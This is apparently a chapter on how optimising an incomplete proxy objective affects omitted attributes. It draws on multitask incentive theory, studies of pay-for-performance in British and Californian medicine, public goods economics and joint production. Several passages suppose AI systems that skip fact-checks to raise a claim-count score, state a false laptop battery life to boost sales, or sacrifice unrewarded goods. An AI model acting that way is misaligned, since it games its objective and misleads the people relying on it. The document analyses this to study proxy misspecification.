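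In one application, a builder is remodelling a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The builder likes working up to a point, so he will put in a certain number of hours for a flat wage, and because he doesn't mind how he divides those hours, he is willing to do it as the homeowner prefers. But if the homeowner offers even a small bonus for finishing on time, the builder gives all his attention to speed, because each hour spent on detail would cost him part of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worthless, so a flat wage is better than any bonus, even if the completion date is perfectly measurable and the builder is indifferent to risk.

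The builder, like the cleaning robot that had finished its floor, is indifferent between his options only until one offers a small gain. But he follows instructions while he is indifferent, unlike the robot, so the homeowner can protect the unmeasured work by not rewarding anything that competes with it.

In the numerical example, the teacher's attention becomes a single pool when *c* reaches 1. She stops teaching thinking skills altogether at a reward of 1/*c*, which is 2 when *c* is 0.5 and about 1.11 when *c* is 0.9. When *c* is 1, any reward above 1, the value she places on a unit of thinking skills, is enough. The usual warning about incomplete objectives fits well when *c* is near 1. When *c* is 0.5 the loss is gradual, and when *c* is negative there is no loss.

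Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose a way to protect unmeasured work without giving up rewards. An employer can assign the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards for performance, and the rest to another person for a flat wage. This helps only if the tasks can be separated. One teacher can drill arithmetic while another leads discussions, but speed and care in building the same wall can't be assigned to different builders.

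Several facts about employment fit the single-pool model. Fast-food companies, for instance, let franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, but typically give the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. These patterns show that employers act as if tasks were substitutes, but they are indirect evidence about *C*₁₂ because they concern contracts, which could have other explanations. A more direct test is to introduce a reward for one task and see what happens to the unrewarded work.

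### British family doctors

In April 2004 the United Kingdom's National Health Service began to pay family doctors' practices according to 146 indicators of quality. Under the scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, up to a quarter of the doctors' income depended on their results. It covered ten chronic conditions but not everything that doctors do for patients who have them. For example, a practice earned points for recording the blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking of a patient with heart disease, but not for recording the same patient's weight or drinking.

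Sutton, Elder and colleagues (2008), in *Record rewards*, used these gaps to look for spillovers, which are changes in unrewarded work that result from rewarding other work. They followed about 391,000 patients aged 45 and over in 315 Scottish practices from 2000 to 2006, and checked each year whether the practice had recorded each patient's blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, alcohol consumption and body mass index. After the scheme began, recording of the rewarded items rose by 19.9 percentage points for patients with the targeted diseases. For the same patients, recording rose by 10.9 points for unrewarded items that clinical guidelines recommended and by 5.0 points for the other unrewarded items. In the journal version, Sutton, Elder and colleagues (2010) report "no obvious evidence of effort diversion".

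A negative *C*₁₂ would easily explain this. Much of the effort of recording anything goes into getting the patient into the room and opening the file, and once the doctor has done that to measure blood pressure, asking about alcohol takes seconds. *Framework for identification and measurement of spillover effects in policy implementation* also describes complementarity as a credible mechanism for the Scottish result.

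The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Sutton and colleagues measured every effect against the recording of unrewarded facts about patients who had none of the five targeted diseases they studied. If practices put less effort into those patients' records than they would have without the scheme, all the estimated gains are too large. Recording rose in every group over the period, but it may have risen more slowly in this comparison group than it otherwise would have. The design cannot detect effort diverted from this group's records, which were the furthest removed from the rewarded work.

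When unrewarded work serves as the comparison, a beneficial spillover can cause the opposite error by making a successful reward look ineffective. Roland and Dudley (2015), in *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care*, describe a British hospital scheme whose early effect on deaths later disappeared, possibly because care for the unrewarded conditions had also improved.

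Healthcare Economist (2010), a blog, raises two further doubts about the Scottish study. First, doctors may have recorded unrewarded facts because they expected the health service to reward them later. This was reasonable, since a 2006 revision of the scheme added a register of obese patients. Second, all five facts are observable in the files, and no analysis of the files would reveal whether doctors listened less carefully or explained less.

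A smaller study had already suggested that unrewarded care improves more when it is for a condition the rewards cover. Steel, Maisey and colleagues (2007), in *Quality of clinical primary care and targeted incentive payments*, compared care in 2003 and 2005 for four common conditions. For the conditions in the scheme, achievement rose from 75 to 91 per cent on six rewarded indicators and from 53 to 64 per cent on 15 unrewarded ones. For osteoarthritis and depression, which were outside the scheme, achievement rose only slightly from 35 per cent, and the rise was not statistically significant. Because the study compared only two points in time, it can't separate the effect of the payments from improvements already under way. The results are consistent with the payments improving unrewarded care for the same conditions but not for others, and they show no decline in care for the conditions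 outside the scheme.

The main evidence of diversion in British general practice comes from Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*. They examined the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices and chose 42 indicators, 23 rewarded and 19 not. For each indicator, they projected the 2000 to 2003 trend forward and compared it with the actual results. They analysed measurement, such as taking blood pressure, separately from prescribing. The table gives the gap between actual and projected achievement in percentage points.

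| Type of work | First year of the scheme | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Neither change in unrewarded work was statistically significant in the first year, but both were by the third. Doran and colleagues conclude that the gains in rewarded care seem to have come at the expense of small losses in unrewarded care.

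These losses are under-supply rather than draining, because unrewarded care kept improving throughout. Practices had a blood glucose result on file for 25 per cent of their patients with high blood pressure in 2000–1 and 78 per cent in 2006–7, but the earlier trend pointed to 91 per cent by then. Whether patients lost anything depends on whether that trend would have continued without the scheme. Doran and colleagues could not test this because the scheme began everywhere at once, leaving no practices for comparison.

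The projections are somewhat doubtful because they extend three years of rapid improvement by another four, and several come close to 100 per cent, where progress usually slows. By the third year, six of the 23 rewarded indicators were also significantly below their projected levels. For example, practices were testing the cholesterol of 92.8 per cent of diabetic patients, against a projected 96.3. Diversion of effort towards rewarded work cannot easily explain these shortfalls. They probably reflect a general slowdown, which would have affected unrewarded care too.

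A slowdown does not explain everything, though. Seven of the nine unrewarded measurement indicators were significantly below projection, and as a group they did much worse than the rewarded ones. Doran and colleagues also tested their method on the years before the scheme, using the first two to predict the third, and found only small errors. On balance, their results are evidence that some effort was diverted, but the amount is uncertain. If the projections are too optimistic, the true loss is smaller than 5.6 points.

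The English and Scottish results may differ partly because unrewarded work gains when it fits into the same appointment as rewarded work and loses when it does not. This cannot be the whole explanation, because several of the indicators that fell short in England concerned patients with heart disease or high blood pressure, whom practices were already calling in for rewarded checks. For example, blood sugar tests for heart patients were below trend, even though they could have used the same visit as the rewarded cholesterol test. The two studies also differ in timing. The Scottish data end with the scheme's second year, and the English losses appeared between the first and third years.

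Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and reported a median shortfall of 1.9 points for unrewarded indicators after three years. All 19 of those indicators come from Doran and colleagues, so the figure is not independent support. The review adds some evidence on work that is harder to count. In surveys, patients reported slightly less continuity of care (seeing the same doctor over time) after the scheme began. In several interview studies, practice staff said that the focus on indicators left less attention for patients' own concerns.

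Ho and colleagues also report that patients with rewarded conditions began to see their doctors more often, while studies of practices' patients as a whole found no change in the number of consultations. If the number of appointments was fixed, other patients must have had fewer. But these findings come from different studies of different patients, so they are only weak evidence that the number was fixed.

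### Californian medical groups

Unlike the British scheme, one in the United States had an outside comparison group. In 2002 the health insurer PacifiCare announced bonuses for Californian medical groups that reached set levels on five clinical measures, such as the share of women screened for cervical cancer. The next year a coalition of six insurers, including PacifiCare, started a programme that made the average group's potential bonuses about ten times larger. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, compared the Californian groups with groups in Oregon and Washington that reported the same measures to PacifiCare but could not earn bonuses.

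Their model distinguishes the kinds of quality that a medical group invests in from the measures that reflect them, which are all the insurer sees. One kind is the ability to find the right patients and schedule their visits. A computer that sends reminders can improve this ability and so raise several screening rates together. Another kind is the care that doctors take when they prescribe. An unrewarded measure can therefore rise because it reflects the same kind of quality as a rewarded measure, or because it reflects another kind that now takes fewer resources to provide. If it reflects one kind that has grown and another that has shrunk, it rises or falls depending on which change affects it more.

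Chlamydia screening seemed likely to benefit from rewards for cervical screening. Both depend on finding and scheduling young women, and medical groups that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The insurers did not reward chlamydia screening until 2004. Relative to the Northwest, cervical screening rose by 3.5 percentage points in the first year of the larger programme and by 6.0 in the second. Chlamydia screening fell by 2.5 points under PacifiCare's first bonuses and by 5.3 when the larger programme began. Once the insurers rewarded it too, the gap was 1.6 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

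The timing is consistent with diversion of effort. The case also shows how hard it is to predict, from what two tasks have in common, whether rewarding one will help or hurt the other. Shared methods might have made these tasks complements, but the tasks may have competed for the limited number of appointment slots that booking staff had to fill.

Performance also fell on some rewarded work. PacifiCare added a measure of whether doctors chose the preferred antibiotics, and performance on it fell by about 3 points relative to the Northwest. Mullen and colleagues suggest that the programmes offered most of their money for finding and scheduling patients, so effort moved away from prescribing even where prescribing earned a bonus. In their model, effort on a task depends on how well it pays compared with other tasks, so a small reward for one attribute may not stop effort from moving to another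 with a larger reward.

A clear fall in one unrewarded measure is weak evidence for a general rule. Mullen and colleagues tested 13 measures against the Northwest over as many as three periods, and with so many comparisons a few would look significant by chance. Two unrewarded measures of heart medication moved by less than a point. Mullen and colleagues conclude that the programmes produced neither a major improvement in quality nor a notable disruption of care. Chlamydia screening is a plausible case of diversion, but most of the results are too weak to interpret.

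The medical studies therefore do not support a single sign for *C*₁₂. The Scottish records show gains in unrewarded work, there were probably some losses in English practices by the third year, and the Californian results are mostly inconclusive. All of these studies concern recorded work. The original concern behind the theory was about things like curiosity and courtesy, on which there is almost no data because nobody measures them.

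### Motives, strength of reward and time

The theory gives a large role to doctors' concern for their patients. Roland and Dudley describe laboratory experiments in which people chose treatments for imaginary patients. Participants could earn more by treating patients too much or too little, but doing so reduced a real donation to a health charity or other participants' payments. In one experiment, practising doctors were much less inclined than students to pursue income at patients' expense, and medical students were less inclined to do so than other students.

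The results in the numerical example depend heavily on such motives. If the teacher gets no satisfaction from teaching thinking skills, she puts no effort into them when *c* is 0.5 or 0, whatever the reward for basic skills. When *c* is −0.5, she still puts in 0.67 units at a reward of 1 and 1 unit at a reward of 1.5, compared with 2 and 2.33 when she does get satisfaction from it. She teaches thinking skills only as long as doing so makes the rewarded task easier. An AI system whose objective omits an attribute resembles this teacher. Complementarity can make the system supply some of the attribute, but only as much as helps with what the objective rewards. The Scottish doctors may have recorded their patients' drinking both because it was easy to ask and because they thought it worth knowing, and the study doesn't show how many would have asked for the first reason alone.

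The rewards in these schemes were also limited. PacifiCare provided on average 15 per cent of the Californian groups' income from fixed payments per patient, and a group of average size could earn at most about $30,000 a year from the first clinical bonuses. The British payments were far larger, but they stopped rising once a practice reached a ceiling, which was 90 per cent of patients for most of the recording indicators that Sutton and colleagues studied. Doran and colleagues note that most practices passed the ceilings for most rewarded indicators in the first year and had no financial reason to go further. An optimiser whose score has no ceiling would keep trying to raise it, unlike these practices or the robot in the small home.

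The response to a mild reward indicates the sign of *C*₁₂ only near the present level of effort, and the sign can change at other levels. Asking about alcohol takes a doctor almost no extra effort when the appointment has a spare minute. If a much stronger reward filled every minute with rewarded checks, the same question would displace one of them, and the two tasks would change from complements to substitutes. Gains in unrewarded work under weak incentives are therefore poor evidence of what strong incentives would do. Losses under weak incentives are more worrying, because stronger incentives would probably deepen them.

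Time matters for a similar reason. If Doran and colleagues had ended their study in the spring of 2005, after one year of payments, they would have found no significant effect on unrewarded care. The losses appeared only two years later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns the state a system reaches once it has finished optimising, and no practice or medical group in these studies came close to that point.

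## Does an attribute escape competition if using it does not use it up?

An attribute can compete for resources even if using it does not use it up, because creating or preserving it can still take resources. A thousand people can look at the same hillside or rely on the same theorem without leaving less of it for anyone else, whereas an hour that a doctor or teacher spends on one person is not available to another. A system rewarded for something else may still have reason to reduce goods like the hillside and the theorem if the resources they require would serve its own goal.

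### Rivalry and excludability

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson distinguished private consumption goods from collective ones. He defined a collective good as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Economists now call such goods nonrival and ordinary private goods rival. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, notes that Samuelson gave no examples until a year later, in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*. His private good was bread, and his public goods were an outdoor circus and national defence.

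Few goods are so clear-cut. The economist Stephen Enke objected that highways, public libraries and hospitals get worse for each user as other people use them. Samuelson agreed that most real cases were blends but defended his model as a description of the extremes. This matters here because heavier use can make a nonrival good rival. Other drivers lose almost no room if a delivery company's routing program sends 50 vans a day down a wide road, but they lose most of the road if it sends 50,000.

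Excludability is separate from rivalry. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, describes rivalry as purely a matter of technology and excludability as a matter of both technology and law. Computer code is nonrival, but encryption or a ban on copying can make it excludable. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to stop anyone from catching them. The two properties are easy to confuse because economists usually reserve the term "public good" for goods that are both nonrival and nonexcludable.

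Rivalry and excludability have different consequences for an omitted attribute. Rivalry affects how many people can benefit from the same unit of a good, while excludability affects whether an objective based on money rewards providing it. Suppose a system's proxy objective is its owner's revenue. A film and a streetlight are both nonrival, but a cinema can charge at the door, whereas whoever installs a streetlight can't charge the people who walk under it. The objective therefore gives the system a reason to show films but not to install streetlights. Neither property determines what a good costs to make.

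### Using a good and providing it

Romer gives the example of a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a computer disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, the firm then makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers would double the output without any more design work, because both factories can use the same design at once. But while the engineers were creating the design, they could not work on anything else.

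Romer's model of a whole economy includes this cost as a constraint:

*H*_Y + *H*_A = *H*

*H* is the economy's fixed stock of human capital, meaning its people's education and training. One part, *H*_Y, goes into producing goods, and the rest, *H*_A, goes into research. New designs appear at the rate *δH*_A*A*, where *A* is the number of existing designs and *δ* is a constant. Existing designs make researchers more productive, and every researcher can use all of them at the same time.

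Now suppose that a system controls this economy and its objective rewards only today's output of goods. It would move all the researchers into production, so *H*_A would be zero and no new designs would appear, even though designs are nonrival. It would keep the old designs, because producers need them and forgetting them would free nobody for other work. If the objective rewarded output over the next 50 years, the system would keep some researchers, but only as many as the later output justified.

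According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Public Goods*, many people can consume a public good at the same time, but this does not mean that many people produce it at the same time, and its marginal cost is like that of any other good.

### Samuelson's condition

Economists have an exact rule for how much of a public good to provide. A person's marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of private goods that person would give up for one more unit of the public good. The marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is the amount of private goods that the economy must give up to produce that unit. For *n* people, Samuelson's condition is:

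MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT

The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* explain it with two roommates, Cecil and Dorothy, who have a joint income of *W* and are choosing a flat. They spend *X*_C and *X*_D on private goods such as chocolate and rent *Y* square feet at *c* dollars each. They can afford any combination that satisfies this inequality:

*X*_C + *X*_D + *cY* ≤ *W*

Suppose another square foot costs $10, and Cecil would pay up to $7 for it and Dorothy up to $5. If he pays $6 and she pays $4, both are better off. If they would pay only up to $5 and $3, a smaller flat could make them both better off, because giving up a square foot would save them $10 and they value it at only $8. When the two amounts add up to exactly $10, neither change can make both of them better off.

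Nonrivalry affects only the left side of Samuelson's condition, where the two amounts add together because both roommates live in the same square foot, whereas only one of them can eat a given piece of chocolate. The right side is the ordinary cost of production. In the notation of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the constraint function is *C* = *X*_C + *X*_D + *cY* − *W*, which rises with both floor space and chocolate. The shared flat is therefore on the same frontier as the private goods, and the exchange property holds because each square foot the roommates give up frees *c* dollars for chocolate.

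### A lane with two households

A numerical example from the same notes can show what happens when an objective omits the public good. Suppose two households on a lane have a joint fund of £300 a month, and a budgeting program divides it between their shopping and electricity for the lane's lamps. In units of £100, each household's benefit is its own shopping money plus √*Y*, where *Y* is the spending on lighting. Both households use the same lamps, and one household's use doesn't reduce the light available to the other.

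Each household's marginal rate of substitution is 1/(2√*Y*), so the two rates sum to 1/√*Y*. The marginal rate of transformation is 1, because each extra pound spent on lighting leaves one pound less for shopping. Samuelson's condition holds when *Y* is 1, which means spending £100 a month on the lamps. The table compares this with two incomplete objectives, and its first two rows assume that shopping money is divided equally.

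| What the program maximises | Shopping | Lighting | Benefit to first household | Benefit to second household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both households' benefit | £200 | £100 | 2 | 2 |
| Shopping money only | £300 | £0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| First household's benefit only | £275, all for the first household | £25 | 3.25 | 0.5 |

When the objective counts only shopping money, the program takes all the funding from the lamps. It moves even the last pound of lighting, worth £20 to the two households together, to gain £1 of shopping. If ten households got the same benefit from the light, £100 of lighting would be worth £1,000 to them, and the program would still give it up for £100 of shopping. Nonrivalry makes the lamps more valuable to the lane without changing what the program gains by switching them off.

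Nonrivalry does help the second household in the last row. The program gives that household no shopping money, but it buys some light for the first household, which the second automatically shares. So a nonrival good can benefit people whose welfare is left out of the objective, provided that the objective includes someone else's benefit from the good.

Even this help is unreliable. In an example from Macmillan's chapter, two neighbours consider building a fountain that costs $80 per foot of diameter. For the first foot, Dale would pay at most $70 and Casey at most $40. The best size for them together is 10 feet, but a system that served only Dale would build nothing, so Casey would have no fountain to share.

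Adding the lamps to the program's objective would solve the problem if their weight were right. That weight is hard to find because it depends on what each household would give up for more light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people have a reason to understate this if they expect to pay accordingly. Samuelson thought this made it impossible to find the best amount through a decentralised market or vote.

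### What does escape

A mathematical proof comes close to escaping competition altogether, because once it exists, keeping it true takes no resources. Romer includes mathematical results among the nonrival goods that outlast the people who produced them.

Someone still has to store a proof, even though using it does not use it up. Romer acknowledges that nonrivalry is an idealisation, since a design has to be stored on paper or a disk, but he considers it justified because copying a design costs very little compared with creating it. A system that gives a proof no weight may still delete the file to free disk space. The proof is protected because it is easy to copy and many people keep copies. Even if the system could reach every copy, finding and deleting them all would take far more resources than the space is worth.

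Most shared goods need some care, even when using them does not use them up. Visitors to the Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona can all admire its fossilised trees at once, but some of them take pieces home. Macmillan's chapter cites the park service's estimate that thieves remove about 12 tons a year. Fines and patrols reduce the losses, but the patrols cost money every year. A budgeting system that takes no wood could still deplete the forest by spending the rangers' wages on something else.

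Other attributes escape competition because they depend on which option a system chooses, not on how much of a resource it uses. If a navigation program finds two routes that take the same time and fuel, and only one passes a hospital, it can take the other and keep the hospital quieter without lowering its score.

Choosing one option over another can use up resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that two people, Bob and Sally, can either fund or not. The station is worth 100 to each of them and costs 150, so it is worth having, but the 150 can't then be spent on anything else. The hospital's quiet is different because neither route uses more time or fuel. If the hospital route became four seconds faster, keeping the hospital quiet would take four extra seconds.

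While both routes take the same time, the program may choose either one. The designer can easily protect the hospital's quiet by adding a rule to avoid the hospital whenever the times are equal, and this rule will never lower the score.

### Does honesty cost anything?

Honesty seems to be an attribute of this kind. "The shop closes at five" takes no longer to write than "The shop closes at six", so a writer who knows when the shop closes saves no time by giving the wrong hour. But a writer who doesn't know has to spend time finding out.

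Suppose an assistant has an hour to write a briefing and is scored on the number of claims in it. Writing a claim takes one minute and checking it takes another four, so the assistant can produce 12 checked claims or 60 unchecked ones. If a fifth of its unchecked claims are false, the longer briefing contains 12 false statements. Here accuracy competes directly with the number of claims for the assistant's time, and maximizing the score means skipping the checks.

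The assistant could also write the longer briefing and mark each claim as unchecked. If each mark takes three seconds, the briefing will have 57 claims instead of 60. Readers still would not know which claims were false, but the assistant would not mislead them about how much it had checked. Marking claims takes far less time than verifying them, but an assistant whose objective gave no weight to this part of honesty would still omit the marks to fit in three more claims.

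Honesty can also conflict with an objective when time is plentiful. Suppose a sales program is rewarded for selling laptops and has accurate data showing that a laptop's battery lasts six hours. Writing "ten hours" takes no longer than writing "six hours" and may sell more laptops. More time or computing power would not remove this conflict, because the program must choose between the true figure and the false one. The thermostat conflict was similar, since two people needed different settings.

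### Harm to goods that many people share

Outdoor air is nonrival in ordinary use, since one person's breathing leaves plenty for everyone else. But being nonrival does not protect it from a factory's smoke, which harms everyone at once because they all breathe the same air.

By-product harm of this kind is an externality. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Externalities and Public Goods* discusses a textbook definition of the term that counts only direct effects and excludes those that work through prices. This distinction helps separate by-product harm from competition. Factory smoke that kills the trees in a park is a direct effect. If the factory bids up local rents until the park's trustees can no longer afford their lease, the park has lost its land to a competing use.

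A shared good can also be destroyed for the resources it depends on. Suppose a thousand people a week enjoy the view of a hill that contains gravel. The view is nonrival because another visitor takes nothing from the rest. But a system rewarded for producing gravel will dig up the hill, and everyone will lose the view. Samuelson's definition covers conflict among the people who enjoy a good, but not conflict between them and someone who wants the material the good depends on.

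Romer's contrast between a design and the ability to add helps explain why a hill is more exposed than a proof. The ability to add is tied to a person, who can be in only one place at a time, whereas a design is not tied to any particular physical object. Many people can enjoy a hill at once, as many can use a design, but nobody can copy the hill to another site before digging starts.

The table applies these distinctions to eight attributes. Upkeep includes whatever people give up by leaving something alone, such as the gravel under a protected hill. The entries describe typical cases, and several would change in unusual ones. Only attention is plainly rival, but every attribute except the proof needs more than minimal upkeep.

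| Attribute | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Cost of provision | Cost of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | No for watching wildlife, yes for hunting | None where it exists, decades of work to restore | Guarding it and giving up other uses of the land |
| Clean air | No, outdoors | None where it exists | Cleaner and often dearer production |
| Attention | Yes | None, but each person's daily supply is limited | Rest |
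| Privacy | Mostly no | None for information nobody has shared | Security and giving up profitable uses of data |
| A proof | No | Often years of work | Almost none |
| Trust | Mostly no | A long record of good conduct | Continued good conduct, even when cheating would pay |
| Code documentation | No | Programmers' time | Revision whenever the code changes |
| Variety in a feed | No between users, but items compete for places on each screen | Places that higher-scoring items could fill | The same places again at every refresh |

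## What happens when measured and unmeasured goods are produced together?

When the same activity produces a measured good and an omitted attribute, the omitted attribute can require almost no extra resources. Alfred Marshall, a British economist of the late nineteenth century, discussed wool and mutton as joint products. If a system's proxy objective counted only mutton, wool would be an omitted attribute, but we might still expect the system to increase it. Whether it does depends on how closely wool output is tied to mutton output and on how much slack the farm has.

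### Fixed proportions

Suppose that a hundred sheep yield one unit of mutton and one unit of wool a year, and that the pasture supports 500 sheep. Let *s*₁ be the mutton the farm delivers and *s*₂ the wool. The farmer can throw either good away at no cost, which economists call free disposal. Delivering 5 units of mutton and 3 of wool therefore takes 500 sheep, and the farmer discards 2 units of wool. The number of sheep needed, in hundreds, is the larger of the two amounts, so the constraint function is:

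*C* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂) − 5

When the farm delivers 5 units of each, cutting the wool to 4 does not lower *C*, because the mutton still needs all 500 sheep. The exchange property fails, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 does not apply.

A farm-management program that maximises mutton will deliver 5 units of it, but its proxy objective gives the same score whether it also delivers 5 units of wool, none, or any amount in between. Nothing competes with the wool for resources, but a small cost could still determine how much of it the program delivers.

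Shearing is such a cost. Suppose that money, not pasture, limits the flock. The farm has £50,000 a year, keeping a hundred sheep costs £10,000, and shearing them costs another £1,000. If the program shears every sheep, it can afford about 455, which yield about 4.5 units of each good. If it shears none, it can keep 500 sheep and produce 5 units of mutton. It will give up all the wool for about half a unit of mutton. Sheep still grow wool and meat together, but the exchange property holds again because collecting the wool takes money that could pay for more sheep. Most domestic sheep need shearing to stay healthy, so in practice the program would probably pay for it to protect the mutton, but it would still gain nothing by cleaning or storing the wool.

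An unmeasured good is safer when nobody can separate it from the measured one. Bees that a farmer keeps for honey also pollinate the neighbouring orchard, and the farmer would gain nothing by trying to stop them.

Producing a measured good can just as surely produce harm. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) represents a language model's output as a list of non-negative amounts, one for each characteristic. Some characteristics are undesirable, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The model's limited abilities restrict the proportions between these amounts, so it may be unable to reduce hallucinations without getting worse in other respects.

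Suppose a model invents at least one reference for every nine real ones. It can list at most 9 real references if it has room for 10, and at most 90, along with 10 invented ones, if it has room for 100. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan show that a larger budget scales up the outputs a designer can obtain from a single model without changing their proportions. More computation does not remove this kind of harm, but a new technique, such as comparing lists from several copies of the model, might.

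### Cheaper together but still in competition

The economists John Panzar and Robert Willig introduced the term "economies of scope" for cases where producing two goods together costs less than producing them separately. If *K*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of producing *x* of one good and *y* of the other, there are economies of scope when:

*K*(*x*, *y*) < *K*(*x*, 0) + *K*(0, *y*)

Shared equipment often makes it cheaper to produce two goods together than separately. Suppose a workshop costs £100 a day to rent, and each table or chair costs £10 in wood and labour. Making five tables and five chairs costs £200 in one workshop, but £300 in two separate workshops.

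Despite this saving, rewarding tables does not help chairs when the budget is fixed. With £200 a day, the workshop has £100 left after the rent, enough for ten pieces of furniture. Each additional table means one fewer chair, so a program rewarded for tables will make ten tables and no chairs.

Economies of scope exist when making two goods together costs less than making them separately, whereas the exchange property concerns what happens to one good when a producer makes slightly less of the other. Because tables and chairs share one rent, the workshop can make more of both than two separate workshops could with the same money. But once it has paid the rent, every pound it spends on tables is a pound it can't spend on chairs. Economies of scope therefore do not make tables and chairs complements in cost in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense.

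### Variable proportions

Farmers can change the proportions of mutton and wool by choosing other breeds or slaughtering sheep at a different age. To represent this, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ now be changes from the farm's present output of mutton and wool, in units where 1 is the largest possible increase in either. The farm can put effort *e*₁ into the activity that raises mutton most and effort *e*₂ into breeding sheep with heavier fleeces, which raises only wool. The two efforts must satisfy *e*₁² + *e*₂² ≤ 1, and they have these effects:

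*s*₁ = *e*₁

*s*₂ = *ρe*₁ + √(1 − *ρ*²) · *e*₂

The number *ρ*, between −1 and 1, is the change in wool that comes with each additional unit of mutton. If the farm raises mutton by draining wet pasture and keeping more sheep, *ρ* might be 0.8. If it fattens the sheep it already has, *ρ* might be 0. If it slaughters sheep before they grow a full fleece, *ρ* might be −0.8.

Eliminating the two efforts gives the feasible set:

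*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*ρs*₁*s*₂ ≤ 1 − *ρ*²

On a graph of mutton against wool, this is an ellipse centred on the present state, (0, 0). It is a circle when *ρ* is 0 and becomes a narrow diagonal band as *ρ* approaches 1 or −1.

A program that maximises mutton sets *e*₁ to 1, leaving nothing for breeding, so mutton ends at 1 and wool at *ρ*. If people value the two goods equally, the highest possible total is √(2 + 2*ρ*). The table compares the two outcomes.

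| Value of *ρ* | Change in mutton | Change in wool | Total when the program maximises mutton | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

When *ρ* is 0.8, wool rises with mutton all the way from the present state to the end, although the program gives wool no weight. People get about 95 per cent of the best possible total. The best outcome for them has about 0.95 of each good, so wool ends up slightly under-supplied.

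The same program would reduce wool on a farm that was already at this best outcome. Mutton would rise from 0.95 to 1, wool would fall from 0.95 to 0.8, and the total would drop from 1.90 to 1.80. Production ties the goods together just as tightly on this farm, but the farm has no slack, so it can get more mutton only by moving effort away from breeding. Goods can therefore conflict at the frontier of the feasible set even if they can rise together everywhere inside it.

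Wool rises if it starts below the level that comes with the most mutton and falls if it starts above that level, so slack alone does not guarantee a rise. A farm with 0.5 of mutton and 0.9 of wool is just inside the frontier, but the program will still reduce its wool to 0.8.

The program stops at 0.8 because the exchange property fails there. While wool is above *ρ* times mutton, giving up a little wool allows more mutton to be produced. That gain shrinks to zero when wool equals *ρ* times mutton, and cutting wool further would reduce the amount of mutton that can be produced.

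This protection holds only if the farm can't discard wool freely. If the program could burn wool without penalty, every amount up to 0.8 would earn the same score, and the amount of wool would again be undetermined.

### Conflict and harmony in the same problem

Engineers who design for several objectives at once have terms for how those objectives relate. Purshouse and Fleming (2003), in *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, say that two objectives conflict when improving one worsens the other, and are in harmony when improving one also improves the other. They add that the same two objectives can be both in conflict and in harmony within a single problem. Objectives are independent if adjusting one never affects the other.

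Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues restate the definitions of conflict and harmony as a test on pairs of solutions in *Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems*. Two objectives conflict if, in at least one pair, one solution is better on the first objective and worse on the second. The conflict is total if this is true of every pair in the region of interest. Harmony has the same two levels, but requires one solution in the pair to be better on both objectives.

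The test gives different answers depending on which states of the same farm are compared. When *ρ* is 0.8, the present state and the program's final state are in harmony because the final state has more of both goods, but the final state and the best outcome for people are in conflict. Along the frontier, the conflict is total by definition, whatever the value of *ρ*.

Data from ordinary farms could therefore mislead a designer. If someone sampled points evenly from the whole ellipse, the correlation between mutton and wool would be exactly *ρ*. A correlation of 0.8 would suggest that a reward for mutton is also good for wool, and for most starting points it would be. But the designer could not tell from the correlation that more mutton always means less wool on the frontier, where an optimiser ends up.

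Three or more attributes make the pattern harder to see. Two of them can then rise together even on the frontier, if a third falls. *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships*, by Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin, gives an example with three objectives. Two of them appear independent according to Kendall's correlation, which compares the number of solution pairs that both objectives rank the same way with the number they rank in opposite ways. A scatter plot shows that the two objectives conflict in one half of the range and rise together in the other, so the two halves cancel out in the correlation.

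The next example has 19 solutions scored on three objectives, and no solution beats another on all three. The correlations between pairs of objectives are −0.30, −0.33 and −0.33, weaker than the −0.5 that counts as strong conflict under the technique. Yet no solution scores above 50 on all three. An omitted attribute might therefore conflict only weakly with each proxy attribute and still fall when a system raises all the proxies together, which checking the attributes in pairs would miss.

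### When can a proxy never mislead?

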